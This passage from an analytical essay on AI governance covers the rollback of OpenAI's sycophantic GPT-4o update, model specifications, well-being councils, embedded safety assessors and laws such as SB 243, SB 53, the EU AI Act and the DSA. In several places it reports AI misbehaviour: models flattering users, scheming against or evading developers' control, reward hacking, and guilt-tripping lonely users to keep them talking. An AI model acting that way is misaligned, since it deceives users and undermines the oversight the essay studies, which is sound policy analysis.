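OpenAI published a brief explanation and then, on May 2, a much fuller one. Willison (2025) quotes its conclusion that personality and other behavioral problems "should be launch blocking," meaning enough to stop a release. OpenAI also admitted that it had not focused on how many people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It promised to give testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and improve its checks on whether models follow the Spec's principles.

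The published rule did not stop the release. The testers said the update felt slightly off, and no public account reports that anyone cited the Spec before the launch. Citing it might not have helped, because OpenAI had no measure of compliance with the rule and no one's approval of the release depended on it. The testers would have had a much stronger case if they could have shown that the update flattered users twice as often as the old model.

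After the release, public ridicule probably mattered more than the rule. People complained because the answers were absurd, and they would have done so even if OpenAI had never published a Spec. But the rule made it awkward for OpenAI to defend the flattery as something users had chosen, which it might otherwise have been tempted to do because of its A/B results. The rule also gave the company a standard for fixing the model. Guo and Wolfe (2026) released a full set of OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the Spec in March of that year.

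Under the four-part test, the rule neither held nor failed. No published forecast shows that withdrawing the update cost OpenAI money, so a conflict with revenue has not been established, and bad publicity explains the rollback at least as well as the rule does. Still, the rule did not stop an update that the company had no stated commercial reason to want, so it would be unlikely to stop one with $40 million at stake.

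### What a text that its author can rewrite is worth

OpenAI staff give final approval to changes in the Spec, and no outsider has to agree. The approvers come from many departments, including product, legal and communications, which makes it harder for one executive to push an edit through. The public-domain license lets critics keep an old edition in circulation, but it does not oblige OpenAI to follow that edition.

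A company may not need to change its text if the wording is loose enough. The law professor Yuval Shany, in work described in the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, observes that Anthropic relies mostly on broad standards rather than clear-cut rules. Shany argues that this choice has implications well beyond drafting style. One is that standards are harder for outsiders to enforce. Two honest reviewers could read the same conversation and disagree about whether Claude was engaging in the way that a trusted friend is engaging.

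A precise rule is easier to check. In March 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to cut down on teasers such as "You'll never believe…". Anyone could write a rule against those and count the violations. But a company can obey such a rule and find another way to keep people talking, and training can lead to the same result.

Under OpenAI's guidance for writing the Model Spec, a reader should be able to take a realistic prompt and write an answer that another reader would recognize as complying with the Spec or violating it. The company uses worked examples to show where the limits are. Mowshowitz's main complaint about the October 2026 edition is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases. A company has the most room to favor its own interests in those cases.

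The published text may not even be the one that shapes the model. In late 2025 a user, Richard Weiss, got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce long passages of an unpublished document about its values, and Amanda Askell confirmed that Anthropic had trained Claude on such a document. Anyone studying the 2023 constitution to learn what Anthropic wanted from that model had been reading the wrong text. Anthropic published the new constitution within two months.

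Even a specification that says the right things does not guarantee that the model will follow it. According to Anthropic figures quoted by Willison, Claude was sycophantic in 25% of conversations where people sought relationship guidance.

The best reply to these objections is that a specification can be useful even if its author is free to rewrite it. OpenAI argues that published rules "constrain change by requiring any change to be explicit." If OpenAI wanted to let a paying companion app encourage dependence, it would have to lower the rule "Respect real-world ties" from root level in a public document. Colleagues would see the proposal, critics could compare the two versions, and reporters would ask which customer had wanted the change. Some executives would decide the contract was not worth the trouble. This deterrent should be strongest for specific, high-authority rules, because weakening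 them is easy to notice.

Publishing a specification discourages a company from openly changing a rule, but does much less to discourage it from leaving the rule in place and training toward something else. The GPT-4o update, for example, required no edit to the text. A developer under commercial pressure therefore has a reason to keep an admirable specification and let the model drift away from it. OpenAI's decision to let behavioral problems block a launch addresses this directly, because the specification can then affect a decision where money is at stake, although the company's own staff still decide which problems are serious enough.

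## Independent review of well-being claims

When OpenAI decided after the GPT-4o episode that behavioral problems could block a launch, it left its own staff to judge how serious each problem was. Company staff also produce most of the figures behind well-being claims. Outside reviewers could check both, but developers use the word "independent" for anything from a panel that meets now and then to a team with desks in the office. Five questions help to tell these arrangements apart:

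1. Who chose the reviewers, and who can drop them?
2. Who pays them?
3. What may they see?
4. May they publish without the company's consent?
5. Must anyone act on their findings?

A single weakness in an independent review can undermine its strengths. For example, a panel that has full access to the company's evidence but doesn't publish its findings can warn only the company, which may already know about the problem.

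### OpenAI's council and its clinicians

OpenAI chose the members of its well-being council itself. *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduces them as researchers in psychology, child development and digital health, whose role is to advise, ask questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. The group included no suicide-prevention specialist, according to the Ars Technica story *OpenAI unveils "wellness" council; suicide prevention expert not included*. The council started with eight members, but by June 2026 OpenAI's page listed six, still under the original date and with no explanation. Andrew Przybylski, a professor who studies human behavior and technology, was among those no longer listed.

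The members have had some practical influence, helping OpenAI decide which parental controls to build first and how to word the alert a parent receives when a teenager seems to be in distress. But OpenAI does not disclose in its announcement whether it pays them. It promises regular check-ins and recurring meetings, but no right to see internal data or publish advice. OpenAI openly acknowledges that "We remain responsible for the decisions we make".

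The company also consults clinicians from its Global Physician Network, who help shape the model's behavior and test its responses in realistic situations. This work is useful, but it isn't independent review, because the same clinicians help define a good answer and judge whether the model gives one.

Anthropic has sought similar advice, for instance from the International Association for Suicide Prevention on how Claude should respond to people at risk. There too, the company decides whom to consult and how to use their advice.

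### The plan for adult content

On October 14, 2025, the day OpenAI introduced the council, Sam Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would offer erotica to verified adults from December. He wrote that OpenAI had mitigated serious mental health problems and could now safely relax its restrictions. The council had met once, for introductions. Altman had not told OpenAI's staff about the announcement, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*.

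Altman defended the plan as a matter of adults' freedom, writing after a backlash, "We are not the elected moral police of the world" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI's account of goods includes both respect for people's choices and the Model Spec's section against encouraging emotional reliance, which OpenAI added the same month. Each side of the dispute could therefore appeal to something the company had published.

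OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026. The members objected unanimously, according to The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. They argued that AI-generated erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would get past the age check. One member warned that the company risked creating a "sexy suicide coach".

OpenAI's age-detection system had mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users under 18, so at that error rate the system could have mistaken roughly 12 million of them for adults.

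That same month OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice president of product policy, who had opposed the feature. Gadget Review's *OpenAI's X-Rated Chatbot Plan Triggers Internal Revolt* reports that the dismissal followed allegations, which Beiermeister denied, and that OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to Beiermeister's safety concerns. The site suspects they were connected, but its only evidence is the timing.

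OpenAI kept the plan after hearing from the council. It had already moved the launch from December to early 2026, and it then postponed it again but said the feature was still coming. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports that a spokesperson described a text-only version, without explicit images, audio or video. On March 25, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the feature indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from those three groups. OpenAI set no new date but did not rule out releasing the feature later.

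The case is unresolved under the four-part test. OpenAI presumably expected adult content to attract subscribers, but it published no forecast, and the investors' objections suggest that some of them expected the feature to lose money. The council used the only power it had. The outcome was also the one the council wanted, though OpenAI kept the plan for about two months first.

The council's claim is weakest on the fourth part of the test. OpenAI was turning toward business customers and coding tools, and it closed its Sora video app in the same week. It also faced lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths. Any of these could explain the decision without the council. Minutes showing that the January meeting changed the minds of executives who wanted to launch would settle whether the council influenced the decision, but the public knows about that meeting only through a newspaper.

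### One claim with numbers

Altman's statement about mental health was a well-being claim, and OpenAI was using it to justify a new product. On October 27, 2025, about two weeks after the statement, OpenAI published figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. A day later, Steven Adler, a former head of product safety at OpenAI, asked the company in The New York Times to prove the claim.

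OpenAI estimated that in a given week 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, these shares come to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, though the groups may overlap.

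No outsider can confirm these estimates, because they come from private conversations that OpenAI sorted with its own detection methods. OpenAI warned that because such conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement could change the figures a great deal. Suppose 7 users in 10,000 show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 16 users in 10,000, more than twice the true number. A detector that missed most cases would undercount them. Publishing the error rates would let readers correct for both kinds of error.

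Outsiders can partly check the claimed 65–80% fall in undesired responses. They could send difficult messages to an old and a new model and have clinicians grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. OpenAI ran a similar test on more than 1,800 responses, and its clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, so a second panel could reach a different figure in good faith. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison once OpenAI withdraws the old model.

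A percentage fall is also hard to interpret without the starting rate. A drop from 20% to 5% and a drop from 2% to 0.5% are both 75% reductions, but the first spares ten times as many people a bad answer. OpenAI did not publish the starting rate for ordinary traffic. All of these figures also describe only what the model wrote, so they don't show whether the people who read it were better off a month later.

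### Raters who choose themselves

Civil-society groups avoid the first problem because they choose to do the reviews themselves. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that rates media for families, worked with Stanford's Brainstorm Lab to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI as sources of mental health support for teenagers. In November 2025 it called all four unsafe for that purpose. The testers found that the chatbots often handled a single explicit message well but missed warning signs scattered through a longer conversation.

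OpenAI had reported weeks earlier that its new model was more than 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations. Both findings could be true, since each side wrote its own test conversations and set its own standard for a good answer. A parent can't tell which test conversations are closer to what a teenager would type.

Self-appointed raters publish what they like, but they see only the public product, and no company has to act on their ratings. They may also have ties to the companies they rate. Common Sense Media became a partner of OpenAI in 2024, and in January 2026 the two backed a joint California ballot measure on children and AI. Common Sense Media published its harsh November 2025 rating during that partnership, which is some evidence that the partnership did not soften the rating.

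### What safety assessors got in late 2026

Developers have given much deeper access to reviewers who study a different risk, that powerful models will escape control or help people cause mass harm. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it was giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models. It also said that, to be independent, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially.

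Anthropic gave six METR staff equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much those redactions matter. It examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks on the work and held about fifteen interviews. They took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

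METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

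Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, then asked Anthropic about the basis for the redactions. The company refused to give the committee the full report. In a December 4 letter sent on the company's behalf, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work". Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, which makes METR's independence more important.

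Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. An accountant with ties that close might have to decline an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This objection is harder to answer, because METR could fix its office arrangements but only Anthropic or a legislature could make METR's access permanent.

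OpenAI followed in November. It had already published principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations, each with its own terms:

- **Apollo Research**, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, is sending six people for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a search for models that subvert attempts to align or control them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavorable.
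- **METR** will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards successful answers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities within that run. The two have also preliminarily agreed on a test of OpenAI's monitoring.
- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing the intended task.
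- **Goodfire** studies the internal workings of models. Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, OpenAI covers its computing costs, and OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends. Transluce controls its report but may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted report goes to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. This arrangement comes closest to answering the fifth question well, though the committee does not have to act.

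| Question | OpenAI's expert council | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose them? | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person |
| Who pays them? | Not public | Nobody at Anthropic, which supplies free model use | Nobody at OpenAI, which covers computing |
| What may they see? | What OpenAI brings to meetings | Internal data, tools and staff | Selected models, tests and transcripts |
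| May they publish? | No published right to | Yes, after redactions | Yes, after redactions, and only on released models |
| Must anyone act? | No | No | No, but a committee that can halt a release gets the full report |

None of the published scopes covers users' well-being. Transluce's work on manipulation comes closest, since a model that used guilt to keep a lonely person talking would be manipulating that person. But Transluce's task is to judge tests that OpenAI already runs, and its terms don't mention dependence or isolation. OpenAI's earlier outside testing didn't cover well-being either. For GPT-5, the subjects OpenAI lists as given to outside teams included autonomy, scheming, laboratory work and cyberattacks.

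The terms could apply to reviews of well-being claims with little change. At Alder, a fictional company that makes a study companion, an embedded reviewer could have read the survey on users' friendships, asked to see the revenue forecast, and reported publicly if the company refused. An expert council would have learned of the survey only if Alder chose to present it.

### Whether staff can talk to assessors

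An assessor's access to employees matters as much as access to files, because employees know things that documents seldom record, such as which survey a team decided not to run. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help assessors find their blind spots, but that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem to have permission to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

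Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. They may not publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can verify it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI responded that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak with more people, and that it expects its relationships with assessors to deepen.

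Five weeks before those agreements, OpenAI had fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported on October 9 that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out.

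Outsiders can't settle who is right without seeing the investigation's findings and the messages. A company may fairly punish an employee who leaks trade secrets, and not every disclosure to an assessor is protected. But the effect on colleagues is the same either way. The three wrote that they feared the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement. An engineer who noticed that a new version was making users more dependent would now have reason to wonder whether it was safe to tell an assessor.

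OpenAI's written policy offers that engineer only partial reassurance. OpenAI says it prohibits retaliation against staff who raise concerns, provides an anonymous hotline, and recognizes their right to report to government agencies, but METR and Apollo are not government agencies. A sentence stating that employees may answer any assessor's question, and that OpenAI will not discipline them for honest answers, would help these reviews more than a longer list of documents.

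### What auditors in Gujarat did when the plants stopped paying them

The best evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays a reviewer comes from a two-year experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). State rules required certain plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution and reported it to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

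The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system, while the rest kept hiring their own auditors. In the reformed system, auditors were assigned to plants at random and were paid a fixed rate from a central pool. Other technicians made unannounced visits to a random sample of sites to repeat the measurements, which is called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

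Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully when the plant was not their client. Plants in the reformed system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, mostly because the worst polluters improved.

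The result is a strong reason for caution about reviews that AI developers arrange for themselves. Working without a fee, as METR and Transluce have done, removes only part of the conflict of interest. An assessor who wants to be invited back still has a reason not to embarrass the developer, and an organization whose work depends on seeing unreleased models may value that access more than money.

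Other parts of the Gujarat experiment are harder to apply to AI. The experiment changed auditors' assignment, payment, checking and bonuses together, so we can't tell which change had the largest effect. Gujarat also had many auditors and hundreds of plants, whereas AI has a handful of leading developers and few groups able to assess them. Randomly assigning reviewers from four organizations that already know the companies well would change less than it did in Gujarat.

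Well-being is harder to audit than factory emissions because it has no standard unit of measurement. A technician can retest a chimney and compare the new reading with the first one and with the legal limit. When OpenAI's clinicians judged whether an answer was acceptable, they disagreed about a quarter of the time. Gujarat's auditors also reported to a regulator that could penalize or close a plant, which helps explain why honest reports led to cleaner air. Unless a law requires an audit and gives someone the power to act on it, an honest report on loneliness would currently go to a company that can decide what to do with it.

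Back-checks are the easiest practice to borrow. A developer that publishes a figure from 1,800 graded answers could give a random 200 of them, with the model names removed, to a second panel that it neither chose nor paid. If the second panel found twice as many bad answers, readers would know to trust the published figure less. A foundation or a levy on developers could fund the panel. The developer would not have to reveal trade secrets, because the panel would need only the answers its model already gives to the public.

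## What the law requires developers to disclose or prove

In Gujarat, a regulator could act on an auditor's honest report. Few officials have comparable power over an AI developer's claims about well-being, but several American and European laws are starting to provide it. Some require developers to publish information, such as their procedures for users who mention suicide. Others require developers to follow what they have published, or set standards that developers must meet regardless of what their own documents contain.

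Only a duty to meet an outside standard determines any of what an account of human goods must contain. A company can satisfy the other two duties, to publish an account and to follow it, even if the account is poor.

| Law | Applies from | Kind of duty | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, on companion chatbots | January 2026 | Publish; outside standard | Injured users | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
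| New York's companion law | November 2025 | Outside standard | State attorney general | $15,000 a day |
| California SB 53, on frontier models | January 2026 | Publish; keep to it | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, on frontier models | January 2027 | Publish; keep to it | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act, ban on harmful manipulation | February 2025 | Outside standard | National authorities | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
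| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | Disclose to the regulator; outside standard | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU Digital Services Act, duties for ChatGPT | January 2027 | Outside standard; audit; publish | European Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover |

At Anthropic's third-quarter rate, a $1 million penalty equals less than eight minutes of revenue, while a penalty of 7% of a year's revenue would be about $4.8 billion.

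### Companion chatbots in California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Its exemption for business tools covers bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help. A general assistant that remembers its users could therefore fall under the law even if nobody markets it as a companion.

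Operators must tell users they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. They must also have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, and publish details of the protocol. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material.

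None of these duties concerns flattery, isolation or emotional reliance. An operator could comply fully and still train its model to make an adult feel guilty for ending a conversation. The extra duties for minors depend on what the operator knows, so if an age-detection system mistakes a child for an adult, the child may never see the reminders.

From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online. The report must contain the number of crisis referrals and a description of the operator's protocols, and nothing else. A rise in referrals could come from more distress among users, better detection, or more users. The law doesn't require operators to report the number of users or the detector's error rate, which readers would need to tell these causes apart.

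The law's main strength is that users injured by a violation can sue for damages, a court order to stop it, and lawyers' fees. Delaware's public-benefit law gives users no such right. If an operator failed to remind 100,000 minors to take breaks, the minimum damages could reach $100 million, but only if each minor could show an injury. Courts have not yet settled whether missing a reminder counts as one.

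A bill to amend the law and strengthen its protections for children passed a floor vote on August 31, 2026, and went to the Senate (LegiScan, *CA SB1119*, 2026).

New York's law is older and broader in one way, since operators must tell every user, including adults, that the companion is not human. They must do this at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Operators must also have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring people to help. Users can't sue under this law, so enforcement depends on the attorney general's priorities.

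### Europe's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to protecting what people would want on reflection. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

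A companion app's character might plead with a subscriber not to cancel. The plea may well be manipulative and may persuade the subscriber to stay, but another month's fee is hardly significant harm. A regulator would need evidence of something worse, such as months of isolation, and would have to link it to the plea rather than to the loneliness that brought the person to the app.

The ban covers techniques that have the effect of distorting behavior, so a regulator doesn't need to find a memo ordering the manipulation. But because the ban uses the word "purposefully", a company could still argue that it doesn't cover habits a model picked up in training. A related ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, and it doesn't list loneliness.

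No regulator is publicly known to have fined a chatbot maker under Article 5. Until a regulator brings a case, the ban mainly gives a company's lawyers a reason to object to the most blatant designs.

### The model specification that the regulator receives

The AI Act also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models. Signing it gives a developer a recognized way to show that it meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed.

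Developers who sign the code's safety chapter must send the Commission's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report must explain how the developer intends the model to operate, including the principles it should follow, how it should rank them when they conflict, the topics on which it should refuse requests, and its system prompt.

The code does not dictate what those principles should be. A developer could state that its model is meant to maximize time in conversation, and the description would still be complete. But the requirement would help when a developer trains a model on an unpublished text, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.5. The regulator should receive the specification the developer intends the model to follow and could compare it with the one on the developer's website, though the public has no right to make the same comparison.

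### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) imposes its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a very large online search engine in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, dated August 31, 2026. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, so nobody can yet have enforced these duties against it.

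Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires a designated company to assess the systemic risks that stem from its service "and its related systems". It must do this every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They include "serious negative consequences to the person's physical and mental well-being", as quoted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*. The company must consider how its algorithms and its systems for selecting advertisements contribute to these risks, and take reasonable measures to reduce them.

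If these duties cover conversation, they also apply to parts of the product that a value specification leaves out, such as advertising. OpenAI had announced ads in ChatGPT across Europe only weeks before the designation. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the company will have to include its advertising system in the risk assessment and keep a public archive of its ads, which would leave a record of, for example, a loan offer placed beneath careful advice about debt.

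Whether they cover conversation is disputed. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which OpenAI says has 159.1 million users in the EU. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the designation as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversation. Vermeulen and Lemoine think there is a case for treating the chat function as a "related system", which would bring it into the risk assessment.

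On the narrow reading, OpenAI would have to examine how ChatGPT selects web pages for someone searching for ways to lose weight quickly, but not whether nightly conversations make a lonely person more dependent. The broader reading seems better to me, because people use search and chat in the same window and often in the same conversation. But the Commission has not announced a position, and OpenAI would have good commercial reasons to resist the broader reading.

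### Who audits the assessment

Article 37 of the DSA also requires an independent audit every year, according to the Council of the EU's summary. Auditors may not have conflicts of interest, and their fee may not depend on the result. But the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2023) defines the auditor as an organization that "the audited provider has contracted". OpenAI will therefore choose and pay its own auditor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the reform.

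Other provisions partly make up for this. Under the official text from the Council of the EU, a company must publish its risk assessment, its countermeasures and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential information from the published versions, but must send the complete reports to the Commission and explain what it removed. OpenAI therefore could not withhold an audit from its regulator the way Anthropic withheld METR's full report from a parliamentary committee.

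The company must also have a compliance department independent of its operations. Its head can warn the board directly, and nobody can remove that person without the board's approval. Outside researchers can apply for internal data to study systemic risks and how well the company reduces them. An outside psychologist could apply for the evidence behind OpenAI's estimates of emotional attachment, provided that the law covers the chat function.

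The early record is discouraging. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) examines the first annual report by the European board that coordinates enforcement of the DSA. The board declined to assess whether companies were complying with their duties, and largely summarized material that was already public. Griffin (2025), in *Governing platforms through corporate risk management*, describes the values the DSA protects, including well-being, as vaguely defined and contestable. A company that writes the first draft of its own risk assessment will therefore usually be the first to define those values.

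### Keeping to one's own framework

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group Midas Project, told Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as an incident that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. A product that made millions of people slightly lonelier would not meet that definition. The law is still worth studying for anyone who wants developers' value specifications to be legally binding, because it shows how companies behave when their own promises become enforceable by law.

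In the first public dispute over California's AI safety law, the Midas Project, a watchdog, claimed that OpenAI broke the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework that sorts models into risk tiers. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, so the watchdog's accusation is not enforcement.

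The accusation is stronger for some risks than for others. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", which leaves it room not to use them. The framework contains no tiers for harmful manipulation, so OpenAI could hardly have assigned one. But it states that OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of loss-of-control risks, and that it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches. A launch report with no section on loss of control is hard to reconcile with those statements.

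### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI already had a voluntary document on severe risks, its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Critics at Not For Private Gain call the newer framework a "watered-down version" of it. They worry that OpenAI has made only its weaker promises enforceable.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (written for the law) |
|---|---|---|
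| Smallest harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion |
| A model at the highest danger level | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No release until the remaining risk is acceptable; no explicit duty to halt development |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will work with third-parties" if it judges deeper testing necessary and testers are available | OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" |
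| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers significant ones | Covers some, for the risk that they evade oversight |
| Manipulation | Left to the Model Spec and other policies | Named as a risk, but the approach is "exploratory" |
| Rivals with weaker safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own, under conditions | No such clause |
| Changes to the text | Review at least once a year | Yearly review, and a public changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update |

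The critics are right about the most burdensome promise, which is to halt development of a leading model. Halting could set a company back months against its competitors, and the promise appears only in the voluntary document. The critics are also right about internal models, which were a factor in the attack on Hugging Face.

The contrast over outside testing is smaller than they suggest, since the voluntary promise has so many conditions that OpenAI could nearly always decline the testing. The newer framework is stricter in other respects. It covers much smaller disasters, and it has no clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. Leaving out that clause helps against commercial pressure, because competition is the most likely reason to relax safeguards.

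OpenAI's May 28 announcement of the new framework offers an answer to these critics, though it was not addressed to them. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, including for practices that go beyond legal requirements. The newer document applies the relevant parts of that framework to specific laws. On this account, nothing has been weakened, because both documents remain in effect and the legal one was only meant to state the minimum.

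This description of how the documents relate is fair, but it concedes the critics' main point. If a company can be fined for breaking its framework, each promise it adds there creates a legal risk, so its lawyers will sensibly advise putting ambitious promises elsewhere. OpenAI's voluntary promises existed before SB 53 and are still there, so this doesn't show that the law made OpenAI less careful. The harm would come if OpenAI later weakened those promises and claimed that complying with the law was enough.

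In September, OpenAI designated Astra as the first model to reach the highest danger level for cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra*. It had slowed some training in August, which suggests that its voluntary safety framework had some force. But the framework did not yet specify the safeguards such a model needs, although OpenAI had expected to add them before any model reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting the framework. Readers should check whether the new version keeps the duty to halt development.

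A law that made developers follow their value specifications would probably have the same side effect. OpenAI might reword its root-level section "Respect real-world ties" as an aspiration, or move it to a blog post. Legislators could reduce this risk by listing subjects that every specification must cover, such as emotional reliance, and by requiring 60 days' public notice before a company weakens a passage. Each company would still write its own account of human goods.

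### Should the state decide what is good for users?

The law could avoid the problem of shrinking promises by setting the standard itself. But many liberal philosophers, including John Rawls, have argued that because people disagree deeply about how to live, a state should not use its power to favor one view of the good life over others. Some people find that confiding in a chatbot makes them braver with their friends, while others find it a sad substitute for friendship. An official who wrote a rule about healthy reliance would have to take a side, and the rule would shape millions of private conversations.

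The objection is also that a government allowed to decide how a chatbot treats lonely people may also want to decide what it tells them about politics. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that would forbid providers from designing it to replace social contact or encourage dependence. Many critics of companion apps would welcome that, but the same draft calls for training data that reflects "core socialist values".

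The usual reply is that much of this law protects people's ability to choose and takes no position on what they should choose. The test in Article 5 of the AI Act is whether someone's capacity to make an informed decision was impaired. The notices in California and New York inform people that they are talking to an AI, and people can then continue the conversation. None of these laws prevents someone from having an AI companion for life.

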